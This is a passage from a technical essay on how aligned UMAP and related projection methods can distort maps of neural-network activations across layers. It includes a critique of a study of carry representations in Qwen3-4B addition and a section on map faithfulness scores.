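A single alignment pull looks negligible at a distance of 1, and even at 10 the attraction is more than three times as strong. However, the software also applies the alignment pull in each repulsion update, and it makes about five of these for every attraction. If each attraction moves only one end of the link, a point gets six alignment pulls per attraction. If it moves both ends, the average is 3.5, because only the first end gets the repulsion updates. Over a whole fit, one adjacent layer contributes between 0.18 and 0.30 per attraction at a distance of 10, which is at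 least as much as the attraction itself.

Whether this causes a tear depends on how well connected the layer is. Suppose that two groups of inputs are unconnected at layer 10 and lie $D$ units apart on its map. At layer 11 the groups join, and a fraction $f$ of each group's links now cross to the other. The links pull the groups together, and the alignment holds them back. If each group has moved a distance $s$ towards the other, the forces balance when

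$$f\,\frac{2b}{D-2s}=c\,\lambda\,s,$$

where $c$ is the number of alignment pulls per attraction and $2b/r$ approximates the attraction at a long distance $r$. This equation has a solution only if

$$D\geq\sqrt{\frac{16\,b\,f}{c\,\lambda}}.$$

When a tenth of the links cross between the groups, the threshold is about 7 units for $c=6$ and 9 units for $c=3.5$. Groups that start closer together than this merge on the map of layer 11, as they should, but groups that start farther apart remain separated by at least half the original gap, even though they are connected in the full space. UMAP maps are often 10 to 20 units across, so gaps of this size are common.

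This rough calculation treats each group as a single point, ignores repulsion within layer 11 and holds the map of layer 10 fixed. Including repulsion would make a tear slightly more likely. Letting the map of layer 10 move would partly close the gap there instead, which is the same leak from late to early layers. If the layers on both sides have the gap, the pull doubles and the threshold drops to 5 to 6.5 units.

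By the same formula, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.001, as the guide does in one of its examples, raises the threshold to between 15 and 20 units, which makes this sort of tear unlikely on most maps. The threshold falls when fewer links cross the gap. If 1% of the links cross it, a gap of 3 units or less could survive. A long, thin curve has few links across any one point, so alignment can probably break a curve more easily than a round cloud of the same size. This would fit the broken curves in the addition study.

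Alignment can also hide a real separation. Suppose two groups, each containing 5% of the inputs, occupy the same place on the map of layer 10 but have no links to each other at layer 11. Only one in twenty of the random pushes on a member of one group comes from the other group, and repulsion fades quickly with distance. By the same kind of calculation, the groups would move only about 2 units apart before the alignment pull balanced the repulsion. If each group is a unit or two wide, the split would be hard to see, and the reader would conclude that the groups separated at a later layer than they did.

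The weights $w$ could soften both effects. The layout code takes them as an argument, so an analyst needs to check how the installed version sets them. One reasonable rule would be to divide the number of neighbours an input keeps between the two layers by the number of distinct neighbours it has across both. This would loosen the alignment most where the neighbourhoods change most. Two lists of 15 neighbours with 10 in common contain 20 distinct inputs, so the weight would be 0.5 and the pull would halve. With 3 in common, the weight would be 0.11.

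Even this rule would not prevent the tear described above. When only a tenth of the links cross the gap, most inputs may keep exactly the same neighbours from layer 10 to layer 11, so their weights would stay near 1 and hold each group in place. The inputs at the boundary, whose neighbours did change, would get lower weights, but they still have strong links to the rest of their own group. Overlap weights would help more when a layer changes the neighbours of nearly all inputs.

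### Aligned maps of BERT

*LayerFlow* gives a practical example of how misleading an aligned map can be. A computational linguist used the LayerFlow software to explore how each layer of BERT represents words with several meanings. For each word, the software collected the word's activations in many sentences and plotted them with AlignedUMAP, PCA or both. It could also draw lines on the map between inputs that are nearest neighbours in the full space, and show the clusters in that space.

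In the aligned maps of "post", which can mean a job, an institution or the act of publishing, many points had false neighbours in the first nine layers, and some true neighbours were missing in layers six to nine. The maps of the early layers were the most misleading. In layers one to four the activations were all very similar, and clustering them in the full space gave one large group with a few outliers, but the maps showed several distinct clusters. Many lines between nearest neighbours ran from one cluster to another, so the full space did not support the separation.

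The case study doesn't establish whether the alignment caused the clusters in layer two. The alignment could have carried structure from BERT's later layers into the maps of earlier ones, but UMAP can also exaggerate small differences without any alignment. The linguist did not compare the aligned maps of "post" with separate UMAP maps of the same layers, which would be easy to do because LayerFlow also offers ordinary UMAP. If the separate map of layer two showed the same clusters, the alignment would not be their cause.

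The other words gave better results. For "strike", the aligned maps of two middle layers showed three clusters that mostly agreed with the full space, while PCA mixed up many nearest neighbours. For "active", the middle layers separated uses before a noun from uses after a verb, and the clusters again matched the full space.

The poor quality score for "cell" in the early layers was a false alarm caused by the clustering step, which put biological cells, prison cells and political cells into one group. The map did keep the three meanings apart, but the gaps were too small for the clustering step to separate them. PCA of the same activations separated biological cells from prison cells along its second axis in layers two, four and five, which supports the linguist's reading.

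Four words explored with one model are too few to estimate how often AlignedUMAP goes wrong. They do show that its reliability can vary from word to word with the same model and software, so a good result for "strike" is no reason to trust the map of "post".

### Choosing the alignment strength

Both dynamic t-SNE and AlignedUMAP leave the alignment strength to the analyst. In *2-MAP*, Liu warns that too much alignment lets constraints from one dataset leak into the map of another, and proposes a way to choose the strength automatically. The loss for two datasets $A$ and $B$ is

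$$C=C_A+C_B+\alpha\sum_i\|y_i^A-y_i^B\|,$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the ordinary UMAP losses and $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the places of input $i$ on the two maps.

2-MAP penalizes the distance between an input's two positions, while dynamic t-SNE penalizes the squared distance. The pull on an input in 2-MAP therefore has the same strength $\alpha$ whether its positions are 1 unit apart or 10. This should make 2-MAP restrict a few inputs that really move a long way less than dynamic t-SNE does.

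2-MAP chooses $\alpha$ so that the aligned maps fit their data about as well as ordinary unaligned maps would. It first makes ten ordinary UMAP maps of each dataset from different random starts and records the mean and standard deviation of their loss. It then fits the aligned maps with $\alpha=0.1$ and keeps dividing $\alpha$ by ten until their loss is less than one standard deviation above the mean.

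Liu tested this on two 100-dimensional datasets that should not align: four clusters and a random walk. The procedure accepted only values of $\alpha$ below about $10^{-6}$, which left the maps practically unaligned. Forcing the alignment with $\alpha=10^{-2}$ gave maps that misrepresented the data. For handwritten digits and a ten-dimensional PCA version of them, the procedure accepted values up to nearly $10^{-3}$, and the maps aligned well.

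The method also worked as intended on two layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier that Liu had trained on photographs of 196 kinds of car. For the training images, the maps of the two layers lined up, which made it easy to find kinds of car that were separate in the final layer but mixed in the one before. For the validation images, the layers were so different that the procedure returned unaligned maps, which is better than showing a relationship that doesn't exist.

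However, the acceptance test can't detect false neighbours, which are unlinked pairs placed close together. UMAP can always lower its loss a little by pushing unconnected clusters farther apart, which makes the losses of two fits hard to compare. To avoid this, 2-MAP leaves all unlinked pairs out of the cost that it compares. False neighbours therefore add nothing to that cost, although the fit itself still repels them. The test might also miss a tear that stretches only a small share of the links, since this could raise the cost by less than one standard deviation.

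For more than two datasets, Liu describes an extension called thruMAP. It fits the first two maps together, then adds one map at a time while holding the previous map fixed. From the third map on, later layers can't affect earlier ones. But each new map inherits any mistakes in the one before it, so in a 36-layer network an early mistake can affect many later maps.

### Straight projections and the Grand Tour

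Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, argue against using neighbour methods to align the maps of successive layers. They propose the Grand Tour instead, which slowly rotates the activations in the full space and projects them onto the screen, so that over time the viewer sees the data from every direction. Rotation and projection are linear, so moving one input doesn't move any of the others.

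They justify this with a principle they call data-visual correspondence, which requires that a change in the data cause a change of similar size on the page. UMAP and t-SNE violate this principle because each point's position depends on all the rest of the data.

A classifier of handwritten digits illustrates the problem. It learned to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21. In a linear projection of the network's ten output probabilities, the 1s move to their own corner at epoch 14 while most other points stay put. In the t-SNE, dynamic t-SNE and UMAP maps, so many points moved that the important ones barely stood out. The t-SNE and UMAP maps also kept changing after the network had largely stabilised, around epoch 30.

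For a classifier of clothing images, UMAP separated sandals, sneakers and ankle boots from the other classes, but it couldn't show whether the network confused all three or only two at a time. In a linear projection, the three classes form the corners of a triangle, and an input that the network scores as half sandal and half sneaker lies halfway between those two corners. Most of the footwear lay along the edges of the triangle, so the network mainly confused two classes at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates that the network confused all three.

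To follow inputs between layers, the method takes the rotation from the network's own weights. For a linear layer with weight matrix $A$, the singular value decomposition gives

$$xA=xU\Sigma V^\top.$$

The Grand Tour already rotates the data through every angle, so it can show $xU$ before the layer and $xU\Sigma$ after it, leaving only the stretching visible. Without this alignment, a layer that multiplies two coordinates by $-1$, which is a half turn, would send every point through the origin to the opposite side of the screen.

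Aligning the maps of successive layers treats rotation as an artefact of representation. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger claim that rotation matters much less than stretching and nonlinear steps. That is reasonable for seeing which inputs a layer separates, but alignment would hide the rotation that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to detect the end of a line.

The method is also harder to apply to language models than to the small classifiers in the article. It requires each layer to depend only on the previous one, and the article leaves networks with parallel branches to further research. In the residual stream, one can use the same projection for every layer and avoid the decomposition, but rotations then show up as movement again. Width is a more serious obstacle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen plane captures on average about 0.05% of the squared distance between two points, so a viewer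 could watch for a very long time before seeing anything useful.

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger accept that neighbour methods make better use of a few dimensions and suit clustering well. They suggest reducing the activations to a moderate number of dimensions with a nonlinear method, then using the Grand Tour for the rest of the reduction. UMAP Tour, which Li and Scheidegger published the following year, does this. It fits a separate 15-dimensional UMAP to each layer, rotates the embeddings of successive layers onto each other with Procrustes alignment, and shows the result with the Grand Tour.

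The extra dimensions prevent some tears unrelated to alignment. Li and Scheidegger show this with a Klein bottle, a closed surface that can't fit into three dimensions without passing through itself. UMAP's repulsion tore the surface apart near the crossing when they reduced it to three dimensions, but not when they reduced it to four. For one middle layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, UMAP's loss kept decreasing until the embedding had about 8 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map of that layer would have distorted it more.

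They also checked how well the 15-dimensional maps preserve the relationships between layers. For four small image classifiers, they compared the Procrustes score of every pair of maps with CKA, a standard score that compares the similarities among inputs at two layers in the full space. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the maps capture which layers resemble each other overall, though an average over all inputs could easily miss a tear that affects only a few.

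The tool's maps of 50,000 photographs suggested that GoogLeNet responds to people even when it classifies other things. At one middle layer, pictures of dogs with people lay near other pictures of people. These pictures had moved towards other pictures of dogs by the pooling layer near the end of the network. Pictures of people holding fish joined the other fish pictures only later, in the fully connected layer just before the final output. Since the maps were fitted separately and then rotated, an alignment penalty could not have caused this delay. UMAP could still have misplaced the pictures, so the timing is worth checking against distances in the full space.

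## Two conflicting maps of how a language model adds

Wen and colleagues have good evidence for the order of points along the continuous curves in their single-layer map. They also claim that alignment broke the curves in their aligned map, but they did not test this.

### One column of a sum

In column addition, a column's raw sum is the total of its digits, and its carry is the number brought in from the right. The digit written under the column is the last digit of the total when the raw sum and the carry are added together.

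The study's appendix includes a wrong answer to 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401. These numbers have twelve digits, while those in the main dataset have ten. The digits in the millions column are 7, 9 and 2, so the raw sum is 18. The parts to the right of that column add up to 899,060, which is less than a million, so the carry is 0 and the correct digit is 8. The model wrote 9, the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

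It was a near miss, since the right-hand part came to almost 90% of a million. Wen and colleagues call this fraction the carry potential and define it as

$$\Phi_p=\sum_{j\geq1}\frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the raw sum of the column $j$ places to the right of column $p$. In the example $\Phi$ is 0.899. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the true carry, which is 0, 1 or 2 when there are three numbers.

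Their theory is that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}\mid\Phi)=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The best fit to the model's off-by-one errors was $\sigma\approx0.05$, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. At that noise level, the model would get the carry wrong about 16% of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.05 from a whole number, about 2% of the time at 0.1, and almost never halfway between two whole numbers.

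### The map of the last layer

The researchers had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 prompts. Each prompt included the start of the model's reply, up to the equals sign. The model wrote one digit per token, starting from the left, and the researchers stopped it at its first mistake so that errors couldn't affect later activations. They chose the sums so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 were equally common at the fifth digit. For each sum, they recorded the 2,560-number activation that produces the fifth digit, taken after the model's final normalisation.

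They mapped these activations with UMAP, using cosine distance, `n_neighbors` of 300 and `min_dist` of 0.3. The map has ten large clusters, one for each digit the model could be about to write. Each cluster contains three strands, one for each carry value. Inputs whose raw sums end in the same digit form a curve that runs through three neighbouring clusters as the carry rises.

| Raw sum ends in | Digit with carry 0 | Digit with carry 1 | Digit with carry 2 |
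|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The cluster for digit 3 therefore contains segments of three different curves. Most wrong answers lie in the sparse regions between clusters. At the fifth digit, 657 of 705 errors were off by one, as a slip along one of these curves would produce.

The map also includes ten landmarks, the output matrix's vectors for the digits 0 to 9. Wen and colleagues write that the landmarks do not alter the geometry of the activations. That is true in the full space, but UMAP treats each landmark as another point that can attract its neighbours. With 300 neighbours per activation, ten extra points probably matter little, and rerunning UMAP without them would be an easy way to check.

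Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT gave similar results. With four numbers to add, the curves overlapped in two dimensions but separated in three. Among small transformers trained only on addition, a partly trained one had continuous bridges between its clusters, while a fully trained one had more isolated clusters. So isolated clusters can appear without alignment, and in that case they may reflect a real change in the model.

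### The aligned map

Wen and colleagues made the aligned map by running AlignedUMAP across all the layers. From layer 1 to layer 23, the sums form a stable pattern of ten large clusters, each divided into ten small ones. The large clusters correspond to the fourth digit of the answer, which the model has just written and now takes as input to predict the fifth. This is unsurprising, because the residual stream starts from that digit's token vector. The researchers are unsure what the small clusters reflect, but suggest either the third digit or a hidden carry signal. The third digit seems more likely, since it has ten possible values and a carry has only three.

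At layer 24 the pattern collapses into an ellipse. Over the remaining layers the ellipse separates into curves, which look disconnected in the last layer. The researchers argue that AlignedUMAP, by penalising large movements, keeps points close to their early clusters and so tears the structure that emerges later.

### Evidence for continuous curves

The researchers also made a t-SNE map of the last layer, which shows the same digit clusters and carry strands. t-SNE tends to exaggerate gaps, so clear bridges on its map would be good evidence of continuity. But in the appendix, the researchers mainly report that the clusters and strands match those in the UMAP map, and they prefer UMAP partly because it preserves "global continuity" better. A PCA map showed only the digit clusters, because its two axes captured just 18% of the variance.

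Distances in the full space are better evidence because they do not depend on any map. For each curve, Wen and colleagues averaged the activations in its middle state and measured the cosine distance from every activation on the curve to that average. The distances form a V when plotted against $\Phi$, with the middle state at the bottom and the two outer states at the tops of the arms. Many errors lie partway up the arms. The pattern holds for most of the ten curves, with exceptions near the two that would have to pass between digits 9 and 0, where the single-layer map has no bridge either.

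These distances show that the activations are in the right order, but three separate clumps could also be in the right order and give a rough V. The errors at intermediate distances make a large gap less likely, though distance from one central point can't show whether the points on an arm form an unbroken chain.

The missing link between 9 and 0 contrasts with some studies of arithmetic, which find circles. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes Llama 3.1 8B finding the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6, with the numbers represented on circles in activation space. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and tasks differ.

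The error rates independently support a graded carry signal. The same pattern, with errors concentrated near whole values of $\Phi$, appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, with $R^2$ of about 0.7 or higher. In Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. There is no obvious reason why a model that handled carries as all-or-nothing symbols would fail more often at $\Phi = 0.95$ than at $\Phi = 0.5$. However, the error rates don't show which layer holds the graded signal or whether the last layer's activations form a continuous curve.

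### What the steering experiment tests

Wen and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction to its last-layer activations. The direction runs from the average activation for "digit 4, carry 1" to the average for "digit 5, carry 2". For four sums, they report how large $\alpha$ had to be to switch the model's answer between 4 and 5.

| Correct digit | Model's digit | $\Phi$ | Push at which the answer switched |
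|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

The two correct answers needed larger pushes than the two errors, as the theory predicts. The thresholds of the two errors are out of order, whereas thresholds that followed the true carry potential $\Phi$ would fall steadily from the top row to the bottom. This is also consistent with the theory, in which an error occurs when the model's noisy estimate of $\Phi$ is on the wrong side of 2. The thresholds therefore follow the model's estimate more closely than they follow $\Phi$.

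Unfortunately, a push at the last layer says little about the shape of the curve. After that point the model only normalises the activation and applies the output matrix. Let $u$ be the output vector for 5 minus the output vector for 4, including any fixed scaling in the normalisation. The rest of the normalisation divides by a positive number, so the model prefers 5 to 4 whenever $u\cdot h>0$. Pushing $h$ along the direction $v$ therefore switches the preference at

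$$\alpha^*=-\frac{u\cdot h}{u\cdot v}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the model already preferred 5 to 4. If the two were nearly tied, a small push is enough to switch its answer, whether the activations lie on a continuous curve or in separate clumps. The same push at layer 26 would be a more informative test, because later layers still have to process the result.

### Reading and correcting the answer

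Probes on the last layer recovered the model's own digit with 98.8% accuracy, the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6%, the carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9%, all from the same activation. A probe for whether the answer was right reached only 82.4%. Wen and colleagues interpret that lower score as a sign that the transition between right and wrong answers is gradual. This is plausible, but a noisy boundary between separate clusters could also lower the score.

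A correction method uses two of these signals to fix mistakes while the model is running. One probe estimates the raw sum and another estimates the potential $\Phi$. The method replaces the model's digit if it doesn't fit the raw sum with any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate comparison, a version without the 0.1 tolerance reached 96.0% given the true carry but only 90.5% given the true raw sum, so the carry estimate is the main weakness.

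The paper goes too far in presenting the correction as causal validation of the geometry. A simpler method, which used one probe to read the correct digit and wrote that digit instead, reached 89.1% on the same model and did better than the two-probe method on Qwen3-8B. Many activations that lead to wrong answers contain the correct information, but a probe can read it from separate clusters as well as from continuous curves. The abstract on the conference page for Wen and colleagues' paper calls the structure "a topological manifold", while the paper calls it "a geometric structure". The paper's wording is better because topology concerns how things are connected, which is the least well established part.

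### Did the alignment tear the curves?

The explanation is plausible, because links between neighbours weaken with distance on the page while the alignment pull grows. But the appendix omits the alignment strength, the window, the number of neighbours and the distance measure. It also includes no run with weaker alignment, so the cause is only inferred from two pictures that may differ in several other ways.

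It is also unclear how the early clusters would break these curves. Those clusters group the sums by the fourth digit. Because the fourth column's digits are random, all ten fourth digits are about equally likely whatever the fifth column's raw sum and carry, and the same is true of the third digit. Each stretch of a late curve therefore contains sums from all the early clusters in about equal numbers. A pull towards those clusters would split the stretch by fourth digit, but it would not separate carry 1 from carry 2, or one raw sum from another. This argument would fail if the small clusters reflected the carry.

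Colouring the last aligned map by fourth digit would test this without requiring a new map. If the early clusters broke the curves, each piece should be mostly one colour. If the pieces have mixed colours and differ by carry or raw sum instead, something else probably caused the breaks.

The alignment could still be what keeps the curves from joining up, even though it let all the clusters merge at layer 24. That collapse changes nearly all of an input's neighbours at once, while a bridge between two stretches of a curve depends on a few links. By the earlier rough calculation with the layout function's default strength, groups merge from as far as 22 to 29 units apart if all their links cross the gap, but from only about 3 units apart if 1% do.

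If the aligned map used UMAP's default `n_neighbors` of 15 rather than 300, that difference alone could explain why one map shows bridges and the other doesn't. There are 30 combinations of carry and last digit of the raw sum, so the 10,000 balanced sums give each combination about 333 members. With `n_neighbors` at 300, almost all the members of a group appear in one another's neighbour lists. If a group loses a tenth of its members, for example because the model made a mistake before the fifth digit, the neighbour lists of the rest must include members of other groups. UMAP would then link groups even if there were a real gap between them. A setting of 300 is three times the maximum recommended in UMAP's API guide.

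**The choice of sums.** The aligned map uses the dataset from the correction experiment, and the appendix does not mention balancing its carries. With random digits, a carry of 1 occurs about two thirds of the time, and carries of 0 and 2 about one sixth each. The number of sums that could form a bridge hardly changes, since on each curve about 118 of the balanced sums and 100 of the random ones have a carry potential within 0.1 of a given threshold. But the groups with carries of 0, 1 and 2 would contain about 167, 667 and 167 sums. At 300 neighbours, every sum in the two smaller groups would have to link outside its group, so the sample and the number of neighbours need to be tested together.

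The trustworthiness scores do not settle the question either. The study reports 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP, all for single-layer maps and neighbourhoods of 50 points. It gives no score for the aligned map. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, but a tear mainly separates true ones. A few false bridges among 10,000 points would also barely lower the average.

### What the aligned map got right

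The jump at layer 24 appears in measurements that don't use a map. Wen and colleagues trained separate probes on every layer. Accuracy for the raw sum, the correct digit and the model's own digit stayed close to chance through the early and middle layers, then rose suddenly at layer 24. The error in predicting $\Phi$ dropped at the same layer. The carry signal was more erratic in the middle layers before it settled.

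They also probed the attention and MLP outputs separately for the carry. Probe accuracy rose in sharp steps for the attention outputs, and accuracy for the MLP outputs mostly followed. Attention therefore probably brings in the carry information from other columns before the MLPs refine it.

Alignment limits movement between neighbouring layers, so it is unlikely to have produced a sudden change by itself. An abrupt collapse on an aligned map is therefore more credible than a smooth transition, which the alignment could have created. The probes identify what changed at layer 24, which the map does not show.

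### A late change that alignment could hide

The model can't use the answer in the form in which it first appears. To study this, Wen and colleagues compared linear probes with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l)=\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U,$$

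where $W_U$ is the output matrix. The full model would first add the updates from all the remaining layers to $h_l$. The logit lens leaves them out, as if the model stopped at layer $l$.

| Layers | Linear probes | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 23 | Near chance | Near chance |
| 24 to 29 | Above 90% | Low |
| 30 to 36 | High | Rises to match the probes |

So for about six layers, a newly trained probe can decode the digit but the model's own output matrix can't. Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* reports a similar order in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct: probes could decode the digits almost perfectly before the activations lined up with the output. Wen and colleagues conclude that the last layers rotate the answer into the coordinates that the output matrix uses.

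If those layers only rotated the arrangement, a single-layer map would look the same before and after, as in the square example, and an aligned map would keep every point in place. A reader of the published aligned map would notice layer 24 but could easily miss the change around layer 30, which the model needs in order to write the digit. The landmarks would not help at layer 27, because the activations there don't yet line up with the output vectors.

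However, the gap between probes and the logit lens doesn't prove a rotation. Belrose and colleagues give other reasons why the logit lens can fail. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every input, and the output matrix may depend on that vector. A few very large coordinates can also distort the result. In two of their models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token instead of a prediction in more than half the layers. The equivalent mistake here would be to return the fourth digit, which is easy to check. The later layers could also write a new copy of the answer in the output coordinates without rotating the old one.

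The tuned lens from the same paper suggests a way to separate these possibilities. It corrects each layer with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned constant $b_l$ before applying the output matrix:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)=\text{LogitLens}(A_lh_l+b_l).$$

One could first fit only the constant at layer 27. If that restored most of the accuracy, the missing average update would explain most of the gap. If not, one could restrict $A_l$ to a rotation and then allow any matrix. Success with a rotation would show that the two layers' coordinates differ by little more than a rotation, but not that the model performs it, since the model could instead write a new copy with the same arrangement as the old one.

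### A rerun that would identify the cause

The rerun should use the same 10,000 balanced sums for every map, with the same activations at the last layer, cosine distance, `min_dist` at 0.3 and no landmarks. Three things then need to vary:

- **Alignment strength.** Zero is the most important value, because it removes the pull but keeps the rest of the AlignedUMAP procedure. The umap-learn guide uses 0.001 in an example, and CZ Biohub's *grassp.tl.aligned_umap*, a tool for biological data, defaults to 0.002. A range of 0, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.02 would cover these. Liu's rule of using the strongest alignment that barely harms each map could supply one more value.
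- **Layers included.** One series should contain all the layers and another only layers 24 to 36. The second has no early clusters to hold the points back.
- **Number of neighbours.** Values of 15, 50 and 300 would show whether the bridges depend on the unusually high setting.

Each combination needs runs with several random seeds and a comparison with an ordinary single-layer UMAP that uses the same number of neighbours. If the breaks remain at zero strength but do not appear in the ordinary UMAP, AlignedUMAP's starting layout is the likely cause. Repeating a few runs with unbalanced sums would test the effect of the sample.

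The result should be a number rather than a visual impression. Each of the ten curves has two joins, one between carries 0 and 1 and one between carries 1 and 2. Two of these 20 joins would have to connect digits 9 and 0, which leaves 18 to test. For each join, one can use the sums on the two adjoining stretches to find the chain of points across the map whose longest step is as short as possible. The size of the break is that step divided by the usual distance between neighbouring points.

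| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Breaks close as the strength falls, and also when layers 1 to 23 are left out | The early clusters tore the curves, as the study argues |
| Breaks close as the strength falls, but remain when layers 1 to 23 are left out | Alignment tore the curves, but through the later layers |
| Breaks remain at zero strength with 15 neighbours and close with 300 | The number of neighbours |
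| Breaks appear only with the unbalanced sums | The choice of sums |

More than one of these causes could contribute. None of the runs needs new output from the language model once the activations are saved. If the number of neighbours is the cause, the single-layer map will need as much scrutiny as the aligned one, because its bridges might exist only at 300 neighbours.

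## Measuring how faithful a map is

A map can put points together that are far apart in the full space (false neighbours) or separate points that are close there (missing neighbours). If the curves in the addition study are continuous, the breaks in its aligned map are missing-neighbour errors. Standard scores measure both kinds of error, but they average over all the points, so a break that affects only a few points may barely change the score.

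### Trustworthiness and continuity

The two most common scores compare each point's $k$ nearest neighbours on the map with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the full space. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, define them as

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big),$$

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}\big(\hat r(i,j)-k\big).$$

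$U_k(i)$ is the set of point $i$'s false neighbours, and $V_k(i)$ is the set of its missing neighbours. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest point to $i$ in the full space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. $\hat r(i,j)$ is the corresponding rank on the map. So a false neighbour lowers trustworthiness more the farther away it is in the full space, and a missing neighbour lowers continuity more the farther away it is on the map. The scikit-learn function *trustworthiness* also takes its ranks from the full space, and uses five neighbours by default.

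The fraction in front of the sums makes the score 0 when every point's neighbours on the map are the $k$ points farthest from it. Real maps never get close to 0. Venna and Kaski note that random neighbours score about 0.5. For 1,000 points and $k=50$, the expected score for random neighbours is 0.512, so a trustworthiness of 0.77 is about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

Improving a map's trustworthiness often lowers its continuity, and vice versa. Venna and Kaski show this with points on a sphere. When their method maximised trustworthiness, it split the sphere into roughly two discs, which creates few false neighbours but separates neighbouring points along the cut. Adding a penalty for missing neighbours pulled the edges closer together. Venna and Kaski generally consider trustworthiness more important, because people mostly look at which points are close together on a map.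 Continuity matters more to someone who wants to know whether a gap is real.

### A tear that the average misses

Suppose a map of 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line cuts the line in the middle and draws the two halves far apart. This is about as bad as a tear in a map of a line can be. The table gives the scores for three neighbourhood sizes, with tied ranks split evenly.

| $k$ | Points affected | Average trustworthiness | Average continuity | Trustworthiness at the cut | Continuity at the cut |
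|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.99999 | 0.9985 | 0.997 | 0.750 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.9998 | 0.9936 | 0.986 | 0.750 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.750 |

At $k=50$, the point just left of the cut loses the 25 neighbours on its right, which the map places farther away than the other 499 points in its half. Its continuity falls to 0.75. But only 25 points on each side have any neighbours across the cut, so the average barely changes. Adding data makes the average even less sensitive to the cut. With 10,000 points and the same $k$, average continuity rises to 0.9994, although the point at the cut still scores 0.75. Trustworthiness is even less useful here, since the neighbours that replace the missing ones are only slightly farther away. The addition study's trustworthiness of 0.995, also measured at $k=50$, therefore can't rule out a tear.

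When $k$ is small compared with $N$, a point's continuity is roughly $1-fq$, where $f$ is the share of its neighbours that the map separates from it and $q$ is their rank by distance from the point in the map, as a fraction of all points. At the cut, $f$ and $q$ are both one half, so continuity is about 0.75. If only a tenth of a point's neighbours lie across a tear, as might happen at a thin bridge, its continuity would be about 0.95 even at the edge.

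Narrow gaps are harder still to detect. If the map separates the halves by only 11 times the usual spacing, a reader would clearly see a break, but the point at the edge still has a continuity of 0.9994 at $k=50$ and 0.997 at $k=10$. The missing neighbours rank just outside the $k$ nearest in the map, so continuity penalises them very little. The share of true neighbours that the map keeps is more sensitive, falling to 90% at $k=50$ and 50% at $k=10$. The longest-step measure suggested for the addition curves responds directly to the width of the gap.

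The obvious remedy is to look at the scores point by point. In *Mapping without visualizing local default is nonsense*, Lespinats and Aupetit (2010) colour the area around each point by its own score instead of averaging the scores. (Their printed formula still divides by $N$, which must be a slip, because they also state that the local scores average to the global one.) They compare the result to a world map. Every flat map tears the globe somewhere, often through the Pacific, but people read it correctly because they know where the tear is.

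They mapped points from the surface of a sphere with five methods. No map was worse than another on both average scores, so they needed the colours to choose a map. One method tore the sphere only along the outer border of its map, so a reader could trust the interior and mentally join the edges. The maps from two other methods had false neighbours almost everywhere.

The same approach works for aligned maps, because it compares each panel only with its own layer. *LayerFlow* shows rates of false and missing neighbours for individual points. An analyst could also subtract each input's continuity on a single-layer map from its continuity on the aligned map of the same layer. Large negative values clustered on both sides of a gap would suggest that the alignment had caused the gap.

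### Distances and movement

Trustworthiness and continuity only use ranks. Normalised stress compares the distances themselves:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two points in the full space and $\delta_{ij}$ is their distance on the map. Lower is better. The raw score changes if someone simply enlarges the map, so analysts usually rescale the distances first. A common way is to standardise both sets to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The formula then reduces to

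$$S=2(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances. Stress and correlation are then the same measurement, and a paper that reports both has not provided two pieces of evidence. High stress is also normal for UMAP, which makes no attempt to preserve the distance between unconnected clusters.

Stability concerns a series of maps. Let input $i$ have activation $x_{i,l}$ at layer $l$ and position $p_{i,l}$ on that layer's map. Its movements in the full space and on the page are

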